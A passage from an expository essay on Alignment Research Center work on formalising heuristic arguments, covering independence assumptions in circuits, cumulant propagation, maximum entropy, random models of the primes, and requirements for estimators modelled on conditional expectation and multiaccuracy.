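- Invariance to repetition and rearrangement: repeating the arguments or changing their order leaves every estimate unchanged.

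Only the rule about repetition and order is formal. It rules out estimators that give an argument more weight when it is repeated, but it does not cover paraphrases. Two differently worded versions of one argument are different members of Π, so an estimator could obey the rule and still count the same reasoning twice.

The other two rules are informal because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "no reason to think related". An argument can be relevant to a quantity without mentioning it. For example, a proof that every prime above 2 is odd need not mention twin primes, but it doubles the first estimate of how many there are. Presuming independence whenever no single argument in Π mentions both quantities also fails, because the parity correction can be split across three arguments. The first shows that a prime x above 2 is odd, the second that x + 2 is odd whenever x is, and the third that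 odd numbers are more often prime. None of these mentions both the primality of x and the primality of x + 2, yet together they relate the two. Defining an irrelevant argument as one that does not change a good estimator's output would be circular, since the requirement is supposed to help identify good estimators.

### Treating every gate as independent

In a Boolean circuit, the simplest way to apply the presumption is to use it at every gate. The algorithm gives each input probability 1/2 and then works through the gates in order. If a gate's two inputs have estimates p and q, it gives

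- an AND gate pq,
- an OR gate 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q),
- an XOR gate p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

The estimate for the last gate is the estimate for the circuit. The algorithm is very fast and needs no arguments. Christiano and colleagues run it on a three-input circuit that ends in the XOR of two AND gates. One way to build such a circuit, with inputs x, y and z, is as follows:

| Gate | Estimate | True probability |
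|---|---|---|
| x OR y | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| x XOR z | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| y OR z | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| (x OR y) AND (x XOR z) | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| (y OR z) AND (x XOR z) | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| XOR of the two AND gates | 30/64 | 2/8 |

The algorithm's estimates are exact for every gate except the last, which is an XOR of two AND gates. The AND gates share the input x XOR z, so they tend to output 1 together. Both output 1 on 1/4 of the inputs, compared with 9/64 if they were independent. The XOR gate outputs 1 only when they differ, so the algorithm, which assumes independence, estimates that it outputs 1 on 30/64 of the inputs instead of 16/64.

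This algorithm always returns a number between 0 and 1, but it breaks linearity. It gives the circuit 3/8 with y fixed at 0 and 1/2 with y fixed at 1. Their average is 28/64, but the algorithm's estimate without fixing y is 30/64. Some failure of this kind was inevitable unless #P-hard problems have fast algorithms, because the algorithm is always right once every input is fixed.

The method is crude, but it gives sensible answers for circuits that designers have tried to make structureless. One example is estimating the probability that some 256-bit input to SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function with a 256-bit output, produces all zeros. If every gate is independent, each output bit is 1 half the time, and each input has probability 2^−256 of giving all zeros. There are 2^256 inputs, so the chance that at least one works is about 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent. According to Christiano and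 colleagues, an argument that shifted this estimate by even 2^−128 would be a major development in cryptanalysis.

### Tracking chosen correlations

The error in the three-input circuit came from a single correlation, so a natural improvement is to use Π to specify which correlations to track. Christiano and colleagues develop this idea for circuits that add and multiply real numbers. The inputs are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. E[X] is the mean of X, and Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y] is the covariance of X and Y.

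1. *Means only.* The estimator adds means at an addition gate and multiplies them at a multiplication gate, which is the independent-gates method again. It estimates the mean of an input's square as 0 × 0 = 0, when the true value is 1.
2. *Covariances.* The estimator now also keeps a covariance for each pair of gates and uses E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y), which is exact. An input has covariance 1 with itself, so the estimate for its square becomes 1. For (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), the factors have means 0 and 1 and covariance 1, because both contain z₂. The estimate rises from 0 to 1, which is correct.
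3. *A product and a third quantity.* Later gates may need Cov(XY, Z), which depends on how all three quantities behave together. The estimator uses E[X]Cov(Y, Z) + E[Y]Cov(X, Z), which would be right if the three followed a joint bell curve.
4. *Arguments.* Tracking every pair is slow in a large circuit, so each argument lists pairs worth tracking. The estimator tracks all the pairs that appear in any argument in Π and treats every other covariance as 0.
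5. *Larger groups.* The joint cumulant of three quantities, κ(X, Y, Z), is the part of E[XYZ] that means and covariances leave over:

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X].

Cumulants are defined similarly for four or more quantities. In full cumulant propagation, arguments can list groups of any size, and the estimator treats the cumulant of any unlisted group as 0.

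The trouble is that the numbers it fills in may be impossible given the numbers it has. To see how this produces a negative probability, take three gates a, b and c in a Boolean circuit, with AND written as multiplication and NOT b as 1 − b. Suppose that each gate outputs 1 half the time and that all three always agree. The covariance of two such gates is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. Π lists the pair a, b and the pair b, c, but leaves out the pair a, c. The estimator therefore uses E[ac] = 1/4. With the three-way cumulant at 0, it gets

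E[abc] = 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 3/8,

where one eighth comes from the means and one eighth from each listed covariance. Its estimate for the probability that a and c are 1 while b is 0 is then E[ac] − E[abc] = −1/8. The true probability is 0. The two listed covariances imply that a and c always agree, while the default treats a and c as unrelated. Adding the missing pair to Π raises both terms to 1/2 and gives the right answer.

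When the missing numbers are covariances, tracking all of them fixes the problem with only a polynomial slowdown. The same failure occurs with missing cumulants of larger groups, and Christiano and colleagues know of no way to fix it without an exponential slowdown. They also reject ignoring the tracked correlations whenever those correlations cause trouble. Suppose A, B, C and D all have mean 0, and that A and B have covariance 1, as do C and D. Cumulant propagation estimates the mean of ABCD as 1. Returning 0 would be safe but would ignore good evidence, and an estimator that did this consistently might have to ignore nearly everything.

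### From pairs to triples

When only the means of two quantities are known, the obvious default is to multiply them to estimate the mean of the product. With three quantities, the relationship within each pair may be known while the relationship among all three still has to be guessed. Christiano and colleagues consider this kind of generalisation the largest difficulty that distinguishes formalising heuristic arguments from formalising proofs.

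An estimator needs a default even when every pair of quantities is known to be independent, because pairwise independence doesn't determine their joint distribution. Let a and b be independent fair bits, and let c equal either a XOR b or its negation. Every pair among the three is independent in both cases, but the probability that all three are 1 is 0 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. The usual guess of 1/8 is halfway between these and seems reasonable.

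Things get worse when the pairs are correlated. Suppose that three bits are each 1 with probability 0.1, and that any two of them are both 1 with probability 0.05. The probability that all three are 1 could be anything from 0 to 0.05. Several rules look like fair extensions of the presumption of independence, and they disagree:

| Rule | Estimate that all three are 1 |
|---|---|
| Multiply the three probabilities and ignore the pairs | 0.001 |
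| Set the three-way cumulant to 0 | 0.013 |
| Treat a and c as independent once b is known | 0.025 |
| Choose the most evenly spread distribution that fits the pairs | 0.037 |

Ignoring the pairs is clearly wrong, since it discards relevant information. Conditioning on b follows Tao's advanced heuristic, but it uses only two of the three known pairs. The other two rules use all the information, but one gives an estimate almost three times the other. The requirements so far don't determine which is better.

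### Maximum entropy

The last rule in the table, the principle of maximum entropy, is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known facts. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. If the only known facts are the probabilities of two events, the highest-entropy distribution makes the events independent, so the principle includes the presumption of independence as a special case.

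Maximum entropy also fixes some of cumulant propagation's failures. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and that X and Z each have covariance 0.9 with Y. If Cov(X, Z) is unknown, cumulant propagation assumes it is 0 and estimates the mean of (X − 2Y + Z)² as −1.2. But Cov(X, Z) cannot be below 0.62. Maximum entropy uses 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an estimate of 0.42. Christiano and colleagues think this is probably the right guess. They can compute it quickly when the known covariances form a chain, with each quantity linked to the next.

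They have two objections to using the maximum-entropy principle in general. The first is that a maximum-entropy distribution may not exist. Suppose someone knows the first five cumulants of X, and they match the standard bell curve except that the fourth is 100 instead of 0. A bell curve mixed with a tiny chance of an enormous value can fit these cumulants as closely as one likes. As the chance shrinks and the value grows, the entropy of the mixture approaches that of the pure bell curve, but no distribution with these cumulants reaches it, and the mean of X⁶ goes to infinity. Cumulant propagation does no better here, because it sets the sixth cumulant to 0 and so gives the square of 100X − X³ a mean of about −9,000, which is impossible for a square. The second objection is that maximum entropy may be too slow to compute. If an estimator knows the joint distribution of every five out of six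 variables, a maximum-entropy distribution does exist, but they know of no way to approximate its answer for all six in polynomial time.

An older complaint about the principle is that "evenly spread" depends on the choice of scale. If all we know about a number r is that it lies between 0 and 1, spreading probability evenly over r gives r a mean of 1/2, while spreading it evenly over r² gives r a mean of 2/3.

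### Cramér's random primes

Number theorists often take their default assumptions from a random model. In 1936 Harald Cramér proposed comparing the primes with a random set that contains each integer n above 2 independently with probability 1/ln n. If a statement holds for the random set with high probability, it is probably true of the primes.

This works well for some questions. *Small scale distribution of linear patterns of primes* (2023) notes that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the model correctly predicts the number of primes between X and X + X^(1/2 + ε) for large X and any fixed ε above 0. The model fails for much shorter intervals. It predicts that an interval of length (ln x)^A near x, for A above 2, contains about (ln x)^(A−1) primes, but Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that the true count differs from this by at least some fixed proportion for arbitrarily large x. *Faster enumeration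 of primes* (2026) points out that the differences he constructed are extremely small. *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* (2019) attributes the failure to the random set being spread evenly over all remainders on division by small primes, including 0.

The same defect makes the model predict infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. *Primes in short intervals* (2020) describes how to repair this by first removing the multiples of small primes, then choosing at random among the remaining numbers with a higher probability. For example, removing only the even numbers gives each odd number probability 2/ln n. A pair (x, x + 1) always contains an even number, so it has probability 0. A pair (x, x + 2) consists of odd numbers half the time and then has probability 4/ln²n, so its overall probability is 2/ln²n, which matches the parity correction. Removing the multiples of more primes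 adds the other corrections and also gives good predictions for larger patterns of primes.

Christiano and colleagues still find random models unsatisfying as a foundation. Each model covers a narrow range of questions, so a general estimator would need a very long list of them. Mathematicians also judge informally when a model applies, and it is hard to decide which corrections to allow. If we could prove any property of the primes and then treat them as a random set with that property, we could support almost any conclusion. One such property is "the set agrees with the primes up to one million, or it contains no twin pairs between one and two million". The primes have this property because they agree with themselves. A random set is extremely unlikely to meet either condition, but it is far more likely to meet the second. So nearly all random sets with the property have no twin pairs between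 one and two million, whereas the primes have thousands. The property is true and easy to prove, so we can only use judgement to reject it as a basis for a correction.

### Does the answer depend on how the question is written?

The presumption of independence applies to the parts of an expression, and one quantity can often be divided into parts in several ways. If each variable is true with probability 1/2, treating the inputs to each gate as independent gives the correct probability of 3/8 for the circuit x AND (y OR z), but 7/16 for the equivalent circuit (x AND y) OR (x AND z), because x appears twice.

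Primes are a more serious case, because the presumption of independence gives three different answers depending on how one applies it. A number x is prime if no smaller prime divides it, and equally if no prime up to √x divides it. Suppose we treat divisibility by different primes as independent, with probability 1/p for each prime p. By a theorem Franz Mertens proved in 1874, the first description gives x a probability of about 0.56/ln x of being prime, and the second about 1.12/ln x. The true density is 1/ln x, and no single prime seems responsible for the error. Christiano and colleagues derive 1/ln x from the first description, but they use the density of smaller primes that the presumption itself predicts, whereas Mertens's theorem uses the actual primes.

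One reply is that a default is only a starting point, because once Π contains a proof that two expressions are equal, respect for proofs makes their estimates equal too. This removes the inconsistency, but it does not determine whether the shared value for the two circuits should be 3/8, 7/16 or something in between. That would require another argument, based on the fact that x appears twice. Christiano and colleagues accept that a default based only on the structure of a statement can be very bad. It would treat "every number has property B" as an endless "and", and so give nearly every such statement probability 0 before any arguments are considered. They hope that good arguments lead to the same estimate whatever the default, but they do not prove this.

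A more basic objection is that the search for one theory may be a mistake. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* was written by someone who left the Alignment Research Center convinced that independence assumptions and logical proof were separate subjects that happen to meet in examples like twin primes. On that view, the presumption of independence succeeds only because simple models often fit. The writer later withdrew part of this criticism. A circuit might always output 0 because its code contains a check that can never succeed, which takes a proof to establish, or because a part that behaves like a random function is very unlikely to output anything else. Explaining such behaviour in general requires both kinds of reason, often in the same explanation. The writer still expects the most ambitious versions of the project to fail, because some true statements have no proof and because cryptography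 can hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour from anyone without the key.

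## How far does the likeness to conditional expectation go?

The requirements so far make proven bounds permanent but otherwise place few conditions on how an estimate should change when new arguments arrive. An estimator could meet them even if its estimates predictably drifted upwards. Probability theory has exact laws for how estimates change with new information, and Christiano and colleagues modelled further requirements on these laws.

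### Conditional expectation and three of its laws

The conditional expectation of a quantity Y given information H, written E[Y | H], is the average of Y over the outcomes that H leaves open. Let Y be the number rolled on a fair die. With no information, the average is 3.5. If the roll is known to be even, the average of 2, 4 and 6 is 4, and if it is known to be odd, the average is 3. Also learning whether the number is prime narrows the outcomes further. An even prime must be 2, while an even number that isn't prime must be 4 or 6, which average 5.

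| Roll | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate with no information | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Estimate from parity | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Estimate from parity and primality | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

These estimates have the smallest average squared error possible with the same information. That error is 2.92 in the first row, 2.67 in the second and 0.67 in the third.

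Now let H contain all the information in H′ and perhaps more. Three laws hold for any quantities X and Y whose squares have finite averages:

- Iterated expectations: E[E[Y | H] | H′] = E[Y | H′].
- The projection law: E[(Y − E[Y | H])·E[X | H] | H′] = 0.
- Taking out what is known: E[E[X | H′]·Y | H] = E[X | H′]·E[Y | H].

The law of iterated expectations means that people cannot expect new information to raise or lower their estimates on average. Someone who knows only that the roll is even estimates it at 4. Learning whether it is prime will change the estimate to 2 with probability 1/3 or to 5 with probability 2/3, so the expected new estimate is still 4.

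Under the projection law, the error in an estimate is uncorrelated with every estimate based on the same information. The law has no standard name, and this one comes from Christiano and colleagues. Suppose someone guessing the roll of a fair die overreacts to parity and guesses 5 for even rolls and 2 for odd ones. The guesses correctly average 3.5, but they are 1 too high on average for even rolls and 1 too low for odd ones. The higher guess has the negative average error, so the average product of guess and error (roll minus guess) is −1.5 instead of 0. Moving both guesses towards 3.5 would improve them. Guesses of 4 and 3 have errors that average 0 for both even and odd rolls, so parity gives no reason to adjust them further.

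Taking out what is known means treating a known quantity as a constant. Anyone who knows that the roll is even also knows that the estimate from parity is 4, so for them the average of that estimate times Y is 4 × 4 = 16.

These laws can be pictured geometrically. Any quantity that depends on the roll can be written as a list of six numbers, one for each outcome, and treated as a point in six-dimensional space. Two lists are at right angles when their average product is 0. The lists that depend only on parity have the form (a, b, a, b, a, b) and make up a plane through the origin. The estimate from parity is the projection of Y onto this plane, meaning the point on the plane closest to Y. The error is the difference between Y and its projection. It is at right angles to every list in the plane, which gives the projection law. The lists that depend on parity and primality form a larger flat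 space that contains the plane. The law of iterated expectations is the fact that projecting Y onto the larger space and then onto the plane gives the same point as projecting Y directly onto the plane.

### The principle of unpredictable errors

Christiano and colleagues start from the informal principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. They base this "principle of unpredictable errors" on a property of Bayesian reasoners, who revise their probabilities by conditioning on what they learn.

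A martingale is a sequence of uncertain numbers in which the expected next value, given everything so far, equals the current one. A gambler's money in a fair game is an example, and so are a Bayesian's successive estimates of a quantity. Suppose a Bayesian's estimate is 90 today, but she expects it to average 92 once she has read tomorrow's report. She already has reason to think 90 is too low, so she should raise her estimate to 92 now. She may still expect a large change tomorrow, as long as the possible rises and falls average out to zero.

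The corresponding requirement on an estimator is iterated estimation. For every expression Y and all sets of arguments Π and Π′ with Π′ contained in Π,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

Here the expression to be estimated is the inner estimate, G(Y | Π), treated as a program that takes no input, runs the estimator on Y and Π, and outputs the result. The requirement therefore makes sense only if G accepts programs as well as circuits, but there seems to be no basic obstacle to that.

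In the example of the twenty digits, the proof π₁₀₁ that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate of the sum Y from 90 to 90.5. Now consider what the estimate would be with π₁₀₂ as well, which proves the second digit. Iterated estimation requires

G(G(Y | π₁₀₁, π₁₀₂) | π₁₀₁) = 90.5.

To see why this is reasonable, let d be the second digit. The inner estimate is 5 + d + 18 × 4.5 = 86 + d. Without π₁₀₂, there is no reason to favour any value of d, so the outer estimate uses 4.5 for d, giving 90.5.

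The second digit is 4, so the program G(Y | π₁₀₁, π₁₀₂) outputs 90. The outer estimate is wrong by half a point, even though the expression that the estimator receives includes the full text of π₁₀₂. A Bayesian, by contrast, cannot read tomorrow's report yet. An estimator can meet the requirement only by not using an argument in its input, which may not be good behaviour.

Christiano and colleagues reply that combining arguments is difficult in general, and that G should consider only the arguments supplied in Π. The same rule allows an estimator to leave 2·2 uncalculated. An argument quoted inside an expression is only text to estimate until Π contains some reasoning about it.

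A later change to the framework may affect this answer. The Alignment Research Center now imagines a family of estimators with different computing budgets instead of a single estimator, according to a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former researcher's critique of the Center's plans. An estimator with a large budget could run one with a smaller budget to find its exact output. It would then make sense to require iterated estimation only when the inner estimate takes too much computation to run.

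### Error orthogonality

The requirement modelled on the projection law is error orthogonality. For all expressions X and Y, and all sets Π, Π₁ and Π₂ with both Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π,

G((Y − G(Y | Π))·G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y, and the second is an estimate of another quantity, X, from the same arguments or fewer. The outer estimator has to estimate their product from the arguments in Π₂.

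Christiano and colleagues describe this product as a subjective covariance. For two quantities A and B, the subjective covariance given Π₂ is G(AB | Π₂) − G(A | Π₂)·G(B | Π₂). When A is the error in the estimate of Y, linearity and iterated estimation make G(A | Π₂) = 0, so only the first term remains. If that term were not 0, the estimate of X would help predict the error in the estimate of Y. But the estimator already had access to every argument behind the estimate of X when it estimated Y, so it should have used that information.

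The four test cases show what the conditions on Π₁ and Π₂ do. Y is again the sum of the twenty digits, X is the first of them, and π₁₀₁ is the only argument considered.

| Π, behind the estimate of Y | Π₁, behind the estimate of X | Π₂, for the outer estimate | Estimate of the product | Conditions met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₁₀₁ | π₁₀₁ | π₁₀₁ | 0 | yes |
| π₁₀₁ | π₁₀₁ | none | 0 | yes |
| none | none | π₁₀₁ | 2.25 | no, Π₂ is not contained in Π |
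| none | π₁₀₁ | none | 8.25 | no, Π₁ is not contained in Π |

When all three sets contain π₁₀₁, the estimate of X is 5 and the estimate of Y is 90.5. The outer estimate of Y is also 90.5, so the expected error is 0, and its product with the estimate of X is 5 × 0 = 0.

If the outer estimator lacks π₁₀₁, it has to allow for ten possible values of the first digit, d. The inner estimate of X is d, and the inner estimate of Y is d + 19 × 4.5 = d + 85.5. Given d, this is also the best estimate of Y, so the expected error is 0 for each value of d. The average of the ten products is therefore 0, even though the outer estimator has no argument about which digit is correct.

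In the third row, only the outer estimator has π₁₀₁. Without that proof, the inner estimates are 90 for Y and 4.5 for X. With it, the outer estimate of Y is 90.5, so the expected error is 0.5 and the product is 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25. The nonzero product is not a fault in the estimator, because an extra proof can reveal errors in an estimate made without it. Error orthogonality does not apply here because it requires Π₂ to be contained in Π.

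In the last row, the estimate of X uses a proof not used in the estimate of Y. The error is now Y − 90, which the outer estimator expects to be d − 4.5 if the first digit is d, so a high digit goes with a positive error. The average of d(d − 4.5) over the ten digits is 8.25, the variance of a random digit. Adding d − 4.5 to the estimate of Y would remove the correlation, and the estimate should change by exactly this amount once π₁₀₁ becomes available.

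### Pulling out known factors

The third requirement is that for all X and Y, and all Π′ contained in Π,

G(G(X | Π′)·Y | Π) = G(X | Π′)·G(Y | Π).

Anyone who has the arguments in Π also has those in Π′, so they can treat the estimate of X based on Π′ as a known constant when it multiplies something else. Let X be the first digit and Y the sum, as before. If Π contains π₁₀₁ and π₁₀₂, then G(X | π₁₀₁) is 5 and G(Y | Π) is 90, so the estimate of G(X | π₁₀₁) × Y based on Π should be 5 × 90 = 450.

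Linearity does not cover this case, because linearity and the constants requirement apply only to numbers written out in the expression. Linearity gives G(5·Y | Π) = 5·G(Y | Π), whereas G(X | π₁₀₁)·Y contains a program that outputs 5 when run.

Extending linearity to every program with a fixed output would bring back logical omniscience. Pulling out known factors requires much less, because it treats as constants only the estimator's own estimates from arguments it already has, and a fast estimator can compute these quickly.

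The condition that Π contains Π′ is necessary here too. If Π is empty, the outer estimator has no proof of the first digit, so G(X | π₁₀₁) is an unknown digit d that is also one of the terms in Y. The estimate of the product is then the average of d(d + 85.5) over the ten digits, which is 413.25. Taking out the factor would give 5 × 90 = 450, but this requires the proof that the first digit is 5, which the estimator was not given. Multiplying the separate estimates, 4.5 and 90, would give 405, which leaves out the correlation between d and Y.

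### How the three requirements are related

In probability theory, the projection law follows from the other two laws and becomes the law of iterated expectations when X = 1. Neither relation carries over fully to estimators.

If X = 1, error orthogonality becomes

G((Y − G(Y | Π))·G(1 | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

Without the factor G(1 | Π₁), linearity would turn this into iterated estimation. But as Christiano and colleagues note, removing the factor requires a further assumption about G. Pulling out known factors is one such assumption. With it, the factor comes out as the number 1 when Π₁ and Π₂ are the same set, and iterated estimation follows.

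Conversely, suppose an estimator satisfies linearity, iterated estimation and pulling out known factors. If Π₂ contains Π₁, then G(X | Π₁) can be taken outside the estimate given Π₂, which leaves the product G(X | Π₁) · G(Y − G(Y | Π) | Π₂). By linearity and iterated estimation, the second factor is G(Y | Π₂) − G(Y | Π₂) = 0, so error orthogonality holds.

This derivation fails when the outer estimator lacks some of the arguments behind the estimate of X, as in the second row of the table. For conditional expectations, one first shows that the product has expectation 0 given the larger body of information, then averages that 0 over whatever is still unknown. The matching step for an estimator is to replace a program that outputs 0 with the number 0, which an estimator without the right arguments may not be able to do.

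### A quantity with only one value

An ordinary conditional expectation averages over a set of possible outcomes, but an estimator has no such set. The sum of the twenty digits is 78 in every logically possible case, so averaging over those cases would make all three laws hold trivially. The ten equally likely digits used above describe what someone might think before calculating, and nine of them are impossible. In the 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues wrote an estimate as Ẽ, a variant of the usual symbol for expectation, but they later changed it to G to stress that estimates are not expected values.

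For conditional expectations, the laws are theorems that follow from the definition of an average. G has no corresponding definition, so for an estimator the laws are requirements that it might fail to meet and that might conflict with other requirements. Keeping estimates of probabilities between 0 and 1, which averages do automatically, has already turned out to be such a requirement.

The comparison with a Bayesian is also limited because Bayesians learn from both inductive and deductive evidence, whereas G should respond only to deductive evidence (Wu, 2025, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*). Suppose that a circuit with 20 inputs outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the circuit's acceptance probability would now expect a 1 on the next random input with probability 101/102. On Wu's account, G's estimate should move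 only from 0.5 to about 0.50005.

The three requirements forbid only the errors that an estimator could predict from its own arguments and defaults. An onlooker who has seen those 100 outputs will confidently predict that the estimate is far too low and will rise gradually as more outputs come in. The estimator can still satisfy iterated estimation, because it treats the remaining outputs as unrelated to the ones it has seen and so expects no drift. Similarly, a Bayesian obeys the laws of conditional expectation even with an absurd prior.

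### Meeting the requirements by special-casing

Christiano and colleagues raise two objections to their own proposal, both of which arise because the requirements concern G's estimates of its own output. The more immediate objection is that an estimator might satisfy the requirements "by fiat". Given a set of arguments Π′, it could check whether the expression it is estimating has the form G(Y | Π), where Π contains all of Π′. If so, it could compute G(Y | Π′) and return the result. Iterated estimation would then hold for every such expression, but the estimator would be no better at anything else.

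They want the property to follow from how the estimator handles expressions in general, and they compare this with a proof verifier. Let V be a verifier whose output V(x, π) is 1 if π proves the statement x and 0 otherwise. The statement "if V(x, π) = 1, then x" always has a proof. If V outputs 1, then π proves x and therefore the whole statement. If V outputs 0, a record of V's calculation proves the statement by showing that its condition is false. Nobody would want a programmer to make V accept every statement of this form automatically. V should check the proof of such a statement as it would any other.

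The comparison explains what is wrong with special-casing but doesn't provide a test for it. A verifier that accepts true statements without checking them violates the definition of a verifier. An estimator with a special case still meets all the requirements it was built to meet, so the only objection is that it doesn't serve their purpose.

It is less clear whether the trick would work if the estimator also had to meet the other requirements. Linearity seems manageable, because the estimator could look for its own estimates among the terms of a sum and apply the trick to each. Respect for proofs could cause more trouble. Someone can run the program G(Y | Π) and write up the run as a proof that it outputs 90. If Π′ contains that proof in a suitable form, the outer estimate must be 90, but the special case returns G(Y | Π′), which may differ. This conflict is hard to construct, however, because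 Π has to contain everything in Π′, so the proof would have to be about a run of the estimator on a set of arguments that includes the proof itself.

Christiano and colleagues don't know whether iterated estimation and error orthogonality narrow down the estimators that satisfy linearity and respect for proofs, or whether a trivial patch could make any such estimator satisfy all four. If a patch is always possible, requiring iterated estimation and error orthogonality would not help exclude estimators like G_lin, whose estimates can shift in response to uninformative proofs.

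### Expressions that contain the estimator's own code

The other objection is that the requirements are of little use to someone designing an estimator G. A designer most needs rules that fix G's output on simple expressions. The constants requirement does this directly, since it makes the estimate for 2 equal to 2. But even the simplest equation that follows from iterated estimation or error orthogonality involves an expression containing all of G's code. Until someone has written that code, it is hard to learn much from a condition on how G treats it. Pulling out known factors probably has the same weakness.

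Iterated estimation does not rule out odd starting estimates. Suppose that, in the example of the twenty digits, an estimator starts with 3.5 for each unknown digit instead of 4.5. Its first estimate is 70, and the proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 71.5. Before it has that proof, its expected next estimate is 3.5 + 19 × 3.5 = 70, as iterated estimation requires. Even an estimator that always returns 0 satisfies all three of the new requirements.

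Allowing expressions to mention the estimator also allows some that cause problems. For any fixed set of arguments Π, one can write a program Y that runs the estimator on Y's own text and Π, then outputs the result plus 1, so Y is always exactly 1 higher than its estimate. Yet linearity and iterated estimation together require G(Y − G(Y | Π) | Π) = 0, so the estimator must expect an error of 0 even though the program's text shows that the error will be 1. This is tolerable as long as Π contains no argument that shows how Y works. If Π did contain a proof that the error is 1, respect for proofs would require the expected error to be 1, and the requirements would contradict each other. As with the patch, such a proof would have to refer to a set of arguments that contains it. Whether that can happen depends on how the formal language lets expressions refer to arguments, which the requirements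 do not specify.

Christiano and colleagues conclude that none of the three requirements is adequate in its present form. They still believe that a good estimator, if one exists, should satisfy some exact version of the principle of unpredictable errors. They also find it plausible that adding one more property to linearity and respect for proofs would leave only estimators that form their estimates reasonably. Their main attempt to find this property replaces the outer G in the nested estimate with an average over a class of similar problems.

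## Should errors average to zero over a class of problems?

Iterated estimation requires G to estimate that its errors average zero. Christiano and colleagues also studied an alternative they call accuracy, which requires the errors to actually average zero over a stated class of problems. Accuracy avoids both of their objections to iterated estimation because it doesn't nest one estimate inside another.

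One could treat the sum of the twenty digits as a member of the class of sums of the sixth digits of √(k + 1), ..., √(k + 20), with k drawn at random from the whole numbers below a billion. Over this range the digits average very nearly 4.5, so the sums average about 90. Iterated estimation allowed an estimator that starts with 3.5 for each digit and one that always returns 0. When given no arguments, these estimators are on average about 20 and 90 too low over this class, so accuracy excludes both.

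### Accuracy with respect to a predictor

Let D be a probability distribution over expressions Y, and let E denote the average over D. An estimator f assigns a number f(Y) to each expression. A predictor X is any other number that depends on Y and may carry information about Y's value.

- f is *X-accurate* if E[(Y − f(Y))·X] = 0.
- f is *self-accurate* if E[(Y − f(Y))·f(Y)] = 0.
- f is *multiaccurate* for a set S of predictors if it is X-accurate for every X in S.

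When X is the constant 1, accuracy means that the errors average to zero. "Multiaccuracy" comes from research on algorithmic fairness, where it describes a predictor that passes every test for bias in a given set.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the definitions with expressions of the form 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Anyone can calculate such an expression, but suppose an estimator uses only part of it:

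| Estimator | 1-accurate | c₁-accurate | Self-accurate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | no | yes | 13 |
| 3c₂ | yes | no | yes | 4 |
| 2c₁ | yes | yes | yes | 9 |
| 2c₁ + 1 | no | yes | no | 10 |
| 2c₁ + c₂ | yes | yes | no | 4 |
| 2c₁ + 3c₂ | yes | yes | yes | 0 |

Suppose the true value is 2c₁ + 3c₂. The estimator 3c₂ has error 2c₁. The product of this error with c₁ averages 2 rather than 0, so the estimator isn't c₁-accurate, and adding 2c₁ removes the error entirely. The estimator 2c₁ + c₂ has error 2c₂, which is positively correlated with the estimate. Multiplying the estimate by 1.4 lowers its average squared error from 4 to 3.2.

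The same thing happens in general. If we add c times X to an estimator f, its average squared error becomes

E[(Y − f − cX)²] = E[(Y − f)²] − 2c·E[(Y − f)X] + c²·E[X²].

The expected squared error of f + cX is lowest at c = E[(Y − f)X] / E[X²], which is 0 exactly when f is X-accurate. So f is X-accurate when adding any nonzero multiple of X would increase its error. The Alignment Research Center describes such an estimator as having "the right amount of X". If f is multiaccurate for several predictors, adding a weighted sum of them doesn't reduce its error either.

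The estimator 0 passes two of the three tests in the table, so accuracy rules out few estimators unless S contains informative predictors. Accuracy is also not transitive. For example, when estimating a standard normal variable Y, the estimator Y + 1 is Y-accurate and the estimator Y is 1-accurate, but Y + 1 is not 1-accurate because it is always 1 too high.

### Merging arguments by regression

Until now, an argument could be a calculation about one expression, such as a proof of the sixth digit of √101. An argument for a whole class has to work on every member, so Christiano and colleagues treat an argument as a program that takes Y as input, such as "calculate the first digit in the sum". G runs this program on whichever Y it receives.

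They call G X-accurate if there is a short set of arguments Π_X such that G(Y | Π) is X-accurate for every Π that contains Π_X. "Short" means that running the arguments takes at most polynomially longer than calculating X. Without this limit, Π_X could simply make G calculate Y. G is self-accurate if, whenever Π′ contains Π,

E[(Y − G(Y | Π′))·G(Y | Π)] = 0.

This closely resembles error orthogonality, with an average over D in place of the outer estimate.

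G must remain X-accurate when other arguments are added, just as a proven bound must continue to hold under respect for proofs. If one argument makes G accurate for X₁ and another makes it accurate for X₂, G's estimate given both arguments must be accurate for both X₁ and X₂. The Alignment Research Center considers this an advantage of accuracy. Iterated estimation and error orthogonality mainly prevent inconsistent estimates, whereas accuracy also requires G to use the information in its arguments and combine it sensibly.

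Least-squares regression meets this requirement. Suppose that m arguments, taken singly, give the estimates X₁, ..., Xₘ. Regression combines them into β₁X₁ + ... + βₘXₘ, with the weights that minimise the average squared error over D. These weights satisfy one equation for each i:

β₁·E[X₁Xᵢ] + ... + βₘ·E[XₘXᵢ] = E[YXᵢ].

Each equation is the condition that the merged estimate is Xᵢ-accurate. The merged estimates are also self-accurate, because an estimate from a smaller set of arguments is a weighted sum of estimates that are available to the larger set too. If adding a multiple of it could improve the estimate from the larger set, regression would have produced different weights for the larger set.

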